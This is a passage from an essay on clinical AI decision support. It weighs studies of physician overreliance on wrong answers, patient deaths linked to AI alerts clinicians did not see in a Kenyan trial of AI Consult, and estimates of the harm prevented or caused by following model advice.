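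The American condition assumes that a physician who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is wrong. Being able to review the basis is useful, but the results of Chanda and colleagues cast some doubt on this assumption. Physicians kept only 8 of 23 right answers when CORA's wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it.

### The cost of withholding a useful tool

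Withholding a model's warnings out of caution may also harm patients. In the study by Korom and colleagues, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician in the group without AI Consult. The tool was running in the background and produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The patient died, and reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care. An infant in the group with AI Consult also died after red alerts, which the clinician may not have seen because the software wasn't yet displaying them reliably.

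Wu and colleagues make the same argument with numbers. Following a model's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of their cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were things they failed to recommend. Doing nothing is a very weak baseline, though, because a patient without AI usually still sees a physician. The comparison is most relevant where a specialist's answer would take months or never come.

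The Kenyan trial gives a fairer comparison because both groups of patients saw a clinician. Its estimates range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult to one more. If those results applied to all of Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, the tool could prevent up to 5,200 failures a year or cause up to 400, with a central estimate of about 2,000 prevented. This is a reasonable argument for continuing to use AI Consult at Penda while collecting better data, but a weaker one for using it in a hospital with on-site specialists, where there may be fewer errors to catch and the edge cases may be harder.
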